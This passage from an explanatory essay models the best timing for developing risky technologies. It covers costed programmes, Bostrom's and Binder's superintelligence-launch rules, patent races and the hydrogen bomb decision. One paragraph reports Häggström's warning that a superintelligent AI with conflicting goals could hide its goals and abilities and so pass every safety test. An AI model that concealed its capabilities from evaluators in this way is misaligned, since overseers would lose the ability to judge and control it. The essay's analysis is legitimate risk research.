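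(r + g)C + (r + s)pD > rV

The new term works like the cost term. Waiting through the first year still saves about $2 billion in cost. It also reduces the expected loss by about $1.25 billion, $1 billion because disaster becomes less likely and $0.25 billion because any disaster would come later. Delaying the benefit still loses only about $1 billion.

Taking the danger into account moves the best time to start from 4.6 years from now to about 7. By then the cost has fallen to $3.5 billion and the chance of disaster to 1.2 per cent. The programme is then worth about $10.8 billion in today's money, compared with $5 billion if it starts at once. A government that ignored the danger and started after 4.6 years would lose only about $0.4 billion.

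| Safety progress (s) | Best wait | Chance of disaster at the start | Value in today's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 6.5 years | 5% | $8.1 billion |
| 5% | 7.4 years | 3.4% | $9.2 billion |
| 10% | 7.5 years | 2.4% | $9.9 billion |
| 20% | 7.0 years | 1.2% | $10.8 billion |
| 50% | 5.7 years | 0.3% | $11.6 billion |

The danger lengthens the wait even when safety does not improve. It lowers the programme's net value, so the government loses less by postponing it while the price falls. Fast safety progress shortens the wait again, because the danger is soon small enough to ignore.

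Safety progress requires research, just as part of the fall in cost requires work in the field. If nobody does the safety research, the top row of the table applies. Moving from that row to the 20 per cent row adds about $2.6 billion to the programme's value, so the government could reasonably spend up to that much on the research.

As long as safety keeps improving, a much larger disaster would delay development by only a few years. If the loss were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the best wait would grow from 7 years to 14. If safety did not improve at all, the expected loss would stay at $50 billion, more than the $20 billion benefit, and the government should never develop the technology.

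### When the disaster would be final

The rule above treats a disaster as a financial loss, which assumes that somebody survives to bear it. For a technology that might end civilisation, it may make more sense to maximise the chance of survival. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that does this for superintelligence. It weighs the one-time risk of launching (the step risk) against the risk that builds up over time from other threats to civilisation, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague (the state risk). The model assumes that a successful launch would end those other threats.

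To come through, humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving the wait by the background hazard, b, and raises the chance of surviving the launch. The best moment to launch is when the two proportional changes are equal. If the danger of launching falls at a steady rate s, that happens when it has fallen to

p = b / (b + s)

Suppose a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction, and this chance falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, the best wait is about 38 years, when the chance that a launch causes extinction is about 0.9 per cent. If other dangers have a 1 per cent chance each year, the best wait is about 17 years, when the chance is almost 9 per cent.

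*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites an estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing such a catastrophe. If those were the only other dangers, the best wait would be far longer, about 100 years. The paper's own guess is that safety progress is slower and steady, with the danger starting at 50 per cent in 2022 and falling by about one percentage point a year. On that guess, a year's delay is worthwhile unless it adds more than about one percentage point of danger from other sources.

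Binder's rule also implies that governments will accept more danger than humanity should. A government that fears conquest or nuclear attack faces a higher yearly chance of its own destruction than humanity does of extinction. If it puts its own yearly chance at 1 per cent, it will launch at a danger of 9 per cent, even if the right level for the world is 1 per cent.

### Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early

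Bostrom asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people now alive the longest lives. He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He puts the average remaining life at 40 years, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

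If the chance that the launch kills everyone is x, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

Raising the figure of 1,400 years hardly changes the threshold. Even a million years would only move it from 97 per cent to just under 100. Lowering the figure matters more, and if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If one person in ten got it and the rest gained nothing, the threshold would still be 77 per cent on average, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit. The model also counts every failure as a quick death, which leaves out outcomes that many people would consider worse, such as permanent servitude.

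Another objection is to the model's use of averages. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of the population that dies. The model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain. Most people would be horrified by either, and anyone who cares about later generations should prefer the outcome with survivors. When a reader raised this objection online, Bostrom replied that he had never meant 97 per cent as an acceptable level of danger. It is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, in a model that leaves out much else.

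### How long Bostrom's model says to wait

Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people continue to die in the meantime. Bostrom takes the yearly chance of death to be 2.5 per cent before a launch (m₀) and 0.07 per cent after a successful one (m₁). Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the danger has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with an individual's chance of dying in place of humanity's chance of extinction. The formula gives these waits for three starting levels of danger.

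| Yearly fall in danger | Launch once danger is at or below | Wait if danger starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

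Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the danger so little. At 1 per cent a year, a danger of 50 per cent falls by only half a percentage point in the first year, while about 2.5 per cent of people die. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early launch, because researchers soon remove most of the danger. The longest waits come when progress is between these extremes. People who launch early accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction if progress is slow, but only 1 per cent at the fastest rate in the table.

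In Bostrom's model, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the wait if life after the launch is longer but no better. When the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the same discount rate shortens the wait to 6.7 years, because impatient people dislike postponing the improvement. People who value each extra century less than the one before should be more cautious.

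Other medical advances could weaken the case for haste. If they halved the death rate, the 9.4-year wait would grow to about 15 years. In his own example, Bostrom supposes that people become confident that the rate of ageing-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year wait for superintelligence would then put their lives at less risk than a 10-year wait does today. Critics complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He agreed in the online discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile.

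### Whose lives count

Bostrom's most important assumption is that only people now alive matter. If the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of 9 years and a 19 per cent chance of extinction at launch. With the same danger and a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of 38 years and a chance of about 0.9 per cent. Most of the difference arises because Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals, while Binder counts the survival of humanity.

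In his essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, and that it measures well-being but mostly ignores what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He rejects as paternalistic the argument that developers could launch anyway because people misunderstand their own interests. He thinks developers should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent.

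Bostrom says that he has left the interests of future generations for later work, and that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström objects that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and he fears that policymakers will take the numbers literally.

In the online discussion, Bostrom said the focus on existing people may be one part of a more complicated view, though he would not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that governments also plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

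The critics' point makes a large difference to the length of the wait. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years in the case where Bostrom's formula gives 9, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6. Life expectancy changes slowly around the date that maximizes it, so even a modest concern for the future justifies a delay that greatly reduces the risk. The early dates therefore apply only to people who give later generations almost no weight.

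### A short pause, and tests that could change the date

The waits in the table are based on safety improving at a steady rate. Bostrom's later models instead include the burst of progress that he expects once researchers can study the finished system. In these models, the burst lasts for weeks or months. Progress then stays fast for about a year, slows for several years and almost stops.

The formula shows why such a burst would justify a short pause. While the danger is falling by 90 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile unless the danger is already below about 1 per cent. Once that rate slows to 2 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the danger is still above 54 per cent. If the danger is between those levels, the developer should hold the system back during the burst and launch it soon after. In Bostrom's calculations the best pause is often between a few months and a few years.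 It is shorter if the nearly finished technology makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people to make biological weapons.

His advice to hurry until the system exists holds in many of these scenarios, but it is risky if the burst is small or if nobody pauses when the time comes. The developer would then have given up years of steady safety work for little in return.

The length of a fixed pause also doesn't depend on what researchers learn during it. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the danger by another fifth. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of failing each test, and likewise for the other levels.

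Before any test, the average danger is 50 per cent. Leaving aside the safety work done between tests, passing one test lowers the average to about 20 per cent, and passing a second lowers it to about 12 per cent. Failing the first test raises the average to about 80 per cent. Such tests are good at identifying the most dangerous systems, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent danger from a 20 per cent one.

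The best policy is then to let test results determine the launch date. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and holds it back if it keeps failing. This is the same option value as in the launch example, but it comes from many weak tests instead of one decisive answer. Bostrom stresses that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

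The model also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test than a safe one. Häggström warns that a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with people's may hide both its goals and its abilities. A system that did this well could pass every test, and each pass would make the developer more confident about launching it.

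## How the chance of being beaten shortens the wait

In the cost-only example, the government could wait 4.6 years without risking anything, because nobody else wanted the technology. If a rival wants it too, the government may lose the prize while it waits, and may also end up less safe than before. To isolate this effect, suppose again that the technology itself is safe.

### Adding a rival to the rule

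The programme still costs $10 billion today, would bring $20 billion and gets cheaper by 15 per cent a year, with a discount rate of 5 per cent. For as long as the government waits, a rival has a chance h each year of developing the technology first. If the rival succeeds, the government loses V − C, the net benefit it was going to get, and suffers K, the positional loss. Waiting pays as long as

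(r + g)C > rV + h(V − C + K)

Without a rival, the government gains about $1 billion by waiting through the first year. If K is zero, being beaten would cost $10 billion, so a 10 per cent yearly chance of being beaten cancels the gain. If K is $20 billion, being beaten would cost $30 billion, and a yearly chance of about 3.3 per cent is enough to cancel it.

A smaller chance still shortens the wait. The government should start when the cost has fallen to ((r + h)V + hK) / (r + g + h), which gives these waits:

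| Yearly chance of being beaten (h) | Best wait if K is zero | Best wait if K is $20 billion | Best wait if K is $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 1% | 3.7 years | 2.7 years | none |
| 2% | 3.0 years | 1.3 years | none |
| 3% | 2.4 years | 4 months | none |
| 5% | 1.5 years | none | none |
| 10% | none | none | none |

Small changes in h matter so much because a government that waits risks a large sum for a small yearly gain. With K at $20 billion, each percentage point of h costs $0.3 billion a year, nearly a third of the gain from the first year of waiting. Waiting also becomes less worthwhile over time, because the net benefit that a rival could take away grows as the price falls.

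Wrongly assuming there is no rival can cost a government much more than wrongly assuming there is one. A government that starts at once when it has no rival gives up $1.9 billion. If it waits the full 4.6 years when the true chance of being beaten is 10 per cent a year and K is $20 billion, its position is worth about $0.8 billion, compared with $10 billion if it had started at once. This gives officials a reason to assume the worst about a rival. But these figures are for a safe technology. With the 5 per cent chance of disaster in the earlier example, an unnecessary early start would cost $5.8 billion instead of $1.9 billion.

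The rule also assumes that losing the race harms only the loser. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is instead about races in which a failure would ruin every competitor.

### Why the rival's chances are hard to estimate

At the end of the Second World War, most American atomic scientists thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Yet the physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that nearly everyone in Washington was surprised. Many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and most thought of the Soviet Union as technically backward.

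The experts' estimate was good, but the government had little evidence to check it against. Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, writes that American estimates of the date varied widely in the late 1940s because the United States knew very little about the Soviet project. The Soviet government considered the same test late. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had first promised a bomb by 1947.

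Waiting to see whether a rival succeeds does not reveal much about h either. Suppose a planner thinks that h is equally likely to be 3 or 10 per cent. Five years without a rival's success are fairly likely in both cases (86 per cent if h is 3 per cent, 59 per cent if it is 10), so they should raise the planner's probability for the lower figure only from 50 to about 59 per cent. Ten such years would raise it to 68 per cent. With K at $20 billion, the planner would need to know which figure was right before deciding whether to wait at all.

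A rival's yearly chance of success isn't really fixed either. A rival that could buy the same programme at the same falling price, and cared about nothing else, would also prefer to wait 4.6 years. It would have no chance of finishing before then, but would almost certainly finish afterwards. The government could beat it by starting a day earlier, but the rival could work this out too and plan to start a day before that.

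### How competition uses up the prize

*Optimal timing of innovations* (Barzel, 1968) models what happens when competitors reason this way. The legal economist David Haddock explains the model with an example about farmers in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986). A farmer in the East earns 200 a year. The same effort on an empty plot in the West would earn 200 in some future year, and earnings there would rise by 10 each year after that. The farmer should move in that year, when earnings in the two places are equal.

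But if the plot belongs to whoever settles it first, someone will settle a year early, accepting an income of 190 instead of 200 in order to own the land when it becomes valuable. Another farmer will then move two years early, and so on. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, someone settles the plot ten years too soon, when it earns only 100 a year. The losses over those ten years exactly cancel the later gains, so the winner gains nothing overall from owning the land.

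Economists call this pre-emption, which means starting sooner than one would alone in order not to be beaten. In the running example, equally able rivals would keep moving the start earlier until the programme was worth nothing to whoever began it. With K at zero, this happens when the cost equals the $20 billion benefit. At a fall of 15 per cent a year, the cost was $20 billion about 4.6 years ago, so the contest would have ended before the government faced a cost of $10 billion.

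So if a technology is still undeveloped when its price is far below its apparent value, something must be holding the rivals back. They may lack the money or the skill, or they may not believe the estimates of cost and benefit. This is some evidence that h is low, although it is little guide to what will happen when the price falls further.

A positional loss makes the contest worse. If K is $20 billion, a country would pay up to $40 billion for a $20 billion benefit, because at that price it loses $20 billion, the same as if it let its rival have the technology. Equal rivals would then start when the cost was $40 billion, and both would end up worse off than if the technology had been impossible.

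Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, describes Barzel's remedy, in which a government could grant or auction the exclusive right to develop a technology. The owner could then wait for the best moment to develop it. Haddock gives the example of mineral rights on the American continental shelf, which the government auctions. The remedy requires an authority that all the competitors obey. Haddock points out that countries that can gain by claiming such rights will compete with each other to claim them.

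Later economists asked whether competition always uses up the whole gain. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), firms weigh the falling cost of adopting a technology against lost profit and a rival's move. Each firm commits to a date in advance, and even identical firms adopt at different times. Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) lets firms change their plans. If one of two firms would do better by going first, the other tries to go slightly earlier, and this continues until going first is worth no more than going second.

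With more than two firms, the payoffs need not become equal. Fudenberg and Tirole find that if the gain from going first is small enough, two firms may both adopt late, at the date that is best for them jointly. They need no contract to do this, because neither has enough reason to adopt earlier.

### When rivals both hold back

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) adds uncertainty. Two firms can each start a research project aimed at the same patent. The patent's value rises and falls unpredictably, which gives both firms a reason to wait. A firm that has started has a fixed chance per year of making the discovery, so a firm that starts second can still win.

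Sometimes the fear of being beaten dominates, and one firm starts early while the other follows later. But both firms may also wait longer than a firm with no competitor would. Once one firm starts, the other has less to gain from waiting, because the patent may soon be gone. It then starts sooner, which shortens the time the leader has to itself. The first firm to start therefore sets off the race, and both may prefer a later race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the course and sprint only near the end.

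In Weeds's formulas, whether rival firms can keep holding back together depends on how volatile the patent's value is. Suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent, the patent's expected value does not grow, and each project has a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year. Firms that hold back together start only when the patent is worth one and a half times as much as a lone firm would require. They can keep this up if the patent's value has a yearly volatility of 50 per cent. At 30 per cent they cannot, because waiting for news is worth less and the temptation to start first is too strong.

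Mutual caution can even delay research too much. Two firms that cooperated fully would start one project early and add the other later if the patent became valuable enough. If each firm instead holds back for fear of prompting the other to start, neither project starts early.

Two governments could hold each other back in the same way, but this would be harder in practice than in the model. In the model, each firm always knows whether the other has started, and a firm that loses is no worse off than if the patent had never existed, apart from the money it spent. A large K strengthens the temptation to go first, and secrecy prevents the quick response that makes going first unattractive.

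### Developing now or looking for better tools

A developer can look for better tools itself before starting the main work, instead of waiting for them. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study two firms that can each develop a product with present methods or first search for a faster method. Their example is the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, in which some companies used an established method and others worked on messenger RNA, which was not yet in practical use. In the model, searching first is always quicker on average, but a rival can still make it the wrong choice.

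Suppose that developing the technology would take ten years on average with present tools, and two years with better tools that a firm must first find. If the firms can see each other's progress, the best strategy depends on how long it takes to find the better tools.

| Average time to find better tools | Average total time using them | What each firm does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 5 years | Searches until it finds them, whatever the rival does |
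| 5 years | 7 years | Searches, but switches to present tools if the rival finds them first |
| 7 years | 9 years | Develops with present tools from the start |

In the last row, both firms choose the slower method because it could succeed at any time, whereas a firm still looking for tools cannot win this year and might lose to its rival. Competition therefore makes firms less willing to look for tools first, even though doing so would have made the work faster.

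The middle row is what Kim and Poggi call a fall-back strategy. It works only when a firm can see what its rival has found. If progress is secret, a firm must either keep searching or, after a while, move some of its effort to present tools in case the rival is already ahead. In the model, a firm that finds better tools prefers to hide them rather than license them when the prize is very large and the law protects firms that were already using an unpatented method. Both firms then spend longer on the work than they would if the tools were shared.

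### The hydrogen bomb decision

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States had to decide how much it feared being beaten to the hydrogen bomb. Some scientists and officials, including the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to develop the weapon as fast as possible. They expected it to be at least a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The New York Review of Books quotes a letter of 5 October from Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, calling for "an intensive effort to get ahead".

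The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October. They thought a determined effort had a better-than-even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and all eight advised against developing it. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to renounce it on ethical grounds and invite other countries to make the same pledge.

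The committee still supported making more atomic bombs, adapting them for use on the battlefield and continuing some research on fusion, the process that powers a hydrogen bomb. It did not argue that waiting would save money. It could not estimate what a hydrogen bomb would cost, or say whether it would destroy more per dollar than atomic bombs.

The dispute was mostly about K. The committee accepted that the Soviet Union might build the weapon whatever the United States did, but argued that the United States could answer a Soviet attack about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States would probably detect another country's test. The weapon's supporters thought that the Soviet Union would eventually succeed, and that giving up the hydrogen bomb would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst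 amount to surrender. If K is that large, almost any chance of being beaten is a reason to start at once.

On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach in March 1951, and these were the main tests that followed. (A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton that of a million tons.)

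| Date | Country and test | Yield | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 1952 | United States, Mike | 10 megatons | The first full hydrogen bomb explosion, from a device too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States, King | 500 kilotons | A very large atomic bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union, Joe-4 | 400 kilotons | A bomb that aircraft could carry, with part of its energy from fusion |
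| 1 March 1954 | United States, Bravo | 15 megatons | A hydrogen bomb that could readily be adapted for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | The first Soviet bomb of the more powerful kind |

The United States was therefore three years ahead with its first explosion and almost 21 months ahead with a design suitable for use.

### What if the United States had waited?

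In the 1975 article and in his book *The Advisors* (1976), York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He thought that, at best, the discovery might have come late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, to agree not to use it. He put the chance of this at much less than even.

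His two main scenarios assume that the Soviet Union ignored American restraint. In both, the United States improves its atomic bombs and tests the 500-kiloton one by November 1952. The Soviet Union tests its 400-kiloton bomb in August 1953, as it really did. The United States detects the explosion, sees that it was partly thermonuclear and starts an urgent programme of its own.

York expected such a programme to take at most 33 months, the actual time from Truman's order to the Mike test, and probably less. Theoretical work and small-scale experiments would have continued in the meantime, and a visible Soviet success would have brought wider support. Fast electronic computers, which were barely running when scientists planned the Mike test, were also in full use a year or so later. York therefore estimated that the first American hydrogen bomb would have come between September 1955 and April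 1956.

In what York called the worst plausible world, the Soviet Union still tests its own two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and the two countries finish at about the same time. In the world he considered most probable, the Soviet test slips to 1957 or 1958. He reasoned that Soviet scientists had learned from the Mike explosion that a much more powerful design existed, and might have found clues to it in the fallout. Without the explosion, they would have needed longer.

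York concluded that waiting would not have upset the nuclear balance even in the worst case. Building a large number of weapons usually takes several years after a successful test, so a few months' difference between first tests would have meant little. According to *What If Truman Hadn’t Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012), the United States had 3,057 atomic weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union had 200. The United States also had long-range bombers and bases close to Soviet territory.

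York's proposal resembles Kim and Poggi's fall-back strategy: keep improving the basic knowledge, watch the rival, and hurry only when the rival shows real progress. This works if the warning comes early enough. In York's worst case, the United States has 27 months between the first warning of Soviet progress and the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and needs 25 to 32 months to build its own.

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, finds the argument broadly convincing but questions the American side of the timetable. Teller and Ulam had their idea in the middle of an intensive programme, during calculations for a test that the United States had planned in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. A later programme might have needed longer to find the same idea. If it had taken an extra year, the Soviet Union would have had the only hydrogen bombs for a year or so, though it would hardly have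 had time to build many.

### What Soviet records have added

York wrote without access to Soviet archives, and later evidence weakens the scenario he considered most probable. According to Holloway, Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the Mike test. They pursued an unsuccessful approach until early 1954, more than a year after the explosion, and only then found the one that worked. So fallout from the American test does not explain how they found it.

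Wellerstein and Geist (2017) argue in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the answer is probably the bomb of August 1953. American experts had dismissed it as a dead end, but Soviet records suggest that it helped its designers find the better design that came later. By August 1955 the Soviet Union also had a larger version of the 1953 bomb ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. The government postponed that test and took the bombs apart after the better design succeeded in November. If the better design had failed, the Soviet Union might well still have had an expensive megaton bomb at about the same time.

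York's estimate of a two- or three-year delay therefore looks too long, and his worst case looks closer to what would have happened. But his conclusion depends less on the delay than on the size of the American arsenal, and the Soviet records do not change what is known about that.

The records also support him on one important point. Holloway reports that Truman's decision, the Mike test and the Bravo test each made the Soviet work more urgent. It is unclear how much of the Soviet speed between 1950 and 1955 was a response to the United States. The Independent's review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* concluded that Soviet research was advancing under its own momentum and that American restraint would not have stopped the arms race. But restraint might still have slowed the Soviet programme.

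### Overrating the rival

The American supporters of the hydrogen bomb were right that the Soviet Union was working on one. Both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time. The supporters also argued, wrongly, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead.

Their case seemed stronger after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying. His confession came too late to influence Truman, but Teller used it to argue for faster development. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, replied in 1952 that anything Fuchs could have passed on about the hydrogen bomb would have misled the Soviet designers, because the early American ideas had turned out to be wrong. Soviet records largely support Bethe. Fuchs told Moscow more than he admitted, but his reports did not lead to a workable design.

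The United States had misjudged Germany much more badly. Many scientists joined the wartime atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build the weapon first. In 1942 the German armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what his work would need. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the scientists were not serious. Germany essentially decided not to build a bomb, and Holloway's interview cites an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people.

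By late 1944 people at Los Alamos could see that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined only because of the German threat, asked to leave. Few of his colleagues did the same. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

A government that starts a programme because it overestimates h may still be right to finish it after correcting the estimate. In the running example, suppose the government has spent $8 billion of the $10 billion cost when it learns that it has no rival. Pausing for a year would save at most $0.4 billion of the remaining cost and lose $1 billion by delaying the benefit, so the government should carry on. Good intelligence about a rival is therefore most useful before the government commits the money.

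That calculation assumes the benefit is still $20 billion. For Rotblat, the only purpose of an American bomb was to deter a German one, so V had fallen to zero and even a small remaining cost was too much. Most of the project's leaders had come to value the bomb for other reasons, including ending the war with Japan.

### Speeding the rival up

The rule at the start treats h as a fact about the rival that the government cannot change. In the nuclear cases, each side's work affected the other's. The Soviet atomic project was still small in May 1945, when its leaders asked for about 400 more people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium. The American project had begun as a race with Germany, but its success greatly accelerated the Soviet project.

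Talk alone could have some effect. Physics Today (1996) describes an October 1945 report in the London *Times* in which the physicist Marcus Oliphant said it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those used on Japan. The news alarmed the directors of the Soviet project. The Soviets responded much faster to Truman's order. Goncharov (1996), in *Thermonuclear Milestones*, found that a top-level committee discussed a Soviet hydrogen bomb within four days. On 26 February the government issued a resolution organising the work.

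If a government's programme takes five years and the rival has a 3 per cent yearly chance of finishing first, the government has a 14 per cent chance of being beaten. If news of the programme doubles the rival's yearly chance to 6 per cent, the government's chance of being beaten rises to 27 per cent, and the programme itself would have caused almost half of the risk it was meant to avoid.

The risk of provoking a rival is a reason to wait if the rival would otherwise stay slow, or if the delay leaves time for an agreement. Otherwise, waiting might only postpone the rival's response. If the Soviet Union had been certain to build a hydrogen bomb at full speed regardless, American restraint would have gained little.

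Keeping the programme secret might avoid provoking the rival, but secrecy on both sides leaves each government to guess at the other's progress. The United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the test of August 1953, and assumed that the Soviet Union was working as hard as it could.

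## Races in which a disaster would hit every competitor

Suppose now that the invented programme has both a danger and a rival, instead of just one, and that a disaster would harm the government just as much if the rival caused it. A government that loses this race still faces the risk of disaster, unlike the loser of a patent race, who avoids any danger in the invention.

### Danger and a rival in one rule

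The programme costs $10 billion, would bring $20 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Each year the cost falls by 15 per cent and the chance of disaster by 20 per cent, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. If the rival's project is as dangerous as the government's own, waiting pays as long as

(r + g)C + (r + s)pD > rV + h(V − C + K)

The expected loss from a disaster, pD, appears only on the left. The government bears that loss whether it goes first or is beaten, so the danger does not change how bad it is to be beaten. But a year's delay makes the technology safer and postpones any disaster, so the danger remains a reason to wait.

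Without a rival, the government gains $2.25 billion by waiting through the first year, compared with $1 billion for a safe technology. If K is zero, a 22.5 per cent yearly chance of being beaten cancels the gain, compared with 10 per cent for a safe technology. If K is $20 billion, the figures are 7.5 and 3.3 per cent.

| Yearly chance of being beaten (h) | Best wait if safe, K zero | Best wait if dangerous, K zero | Best wait if safe, K $20 billion | Best wait if dangerous, K $20 billion |
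| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.6 years | 7.0 years | 4.6 years | 7.0 years |
| 1% | 3.7 years | 6.2 years | 2.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 3% | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 4 months | 2.9 years |
| 5% | 1.5 years | 3.8 years | none | 1.3 years |
| 10% | none | 2.1 years | none | none |

The government would have even more reason to wait if a disaster harmed only the country responsible. The loser of the race would then escape the danger, so being beaten would cost $5 billion instead of $10 billion (with K at zero), and the government could tolerate a 45 per cent chance of it each year.

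The rule assumes that the rival's project gets safer at the same rate as the government's. If the government kept its safety research secret and the rival did none, after five years the government's chance of disaster would be about 1.8 per cent and the rival's would still be 5 per cent. Losing the race would then cost about $3 billion more. Sharing safety research with a rival therefore removes one reason to hurry.

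### When the rival is more careless

If the rival's chance of disaster is q, being beaten costs V − C + K + (q − p)D. A 10 per cent chance of disaster adds $5 billion to this cost. If K is zero, a 15 per cent yearly chance of being beaten is then enough to cancel the gain from waiting, down from 22.5 per cent. A 25 per cent chance of disaster lowers that threshold to 7.5 per cent, the same effect as a K of $20 billion.

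Tan calls the extra term the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people who most fear a disaster may have the strongest reason to go first. In the combined rule, a larger disaster strengthens the case for hurrying only if h(q − p) is greater than (r + s)p. This means h must exceed 25 per cent if the rival is twice as dangerous as the government, but only 6.25 per cent if the rival is five times as dangerous.

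If each side believes the other is more careless, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong. Tan points out that several heads of AI companies have justified joining the race by claiming to be safer than their competitors.

### Cutting precautions to win

Competitors can also speed up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

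Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know about capability before they choose their safety levels:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
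| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More information makes the two hostile teams in the top row much more dangerous. When neither knows who is ahead, a team that cuts safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but adds a point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

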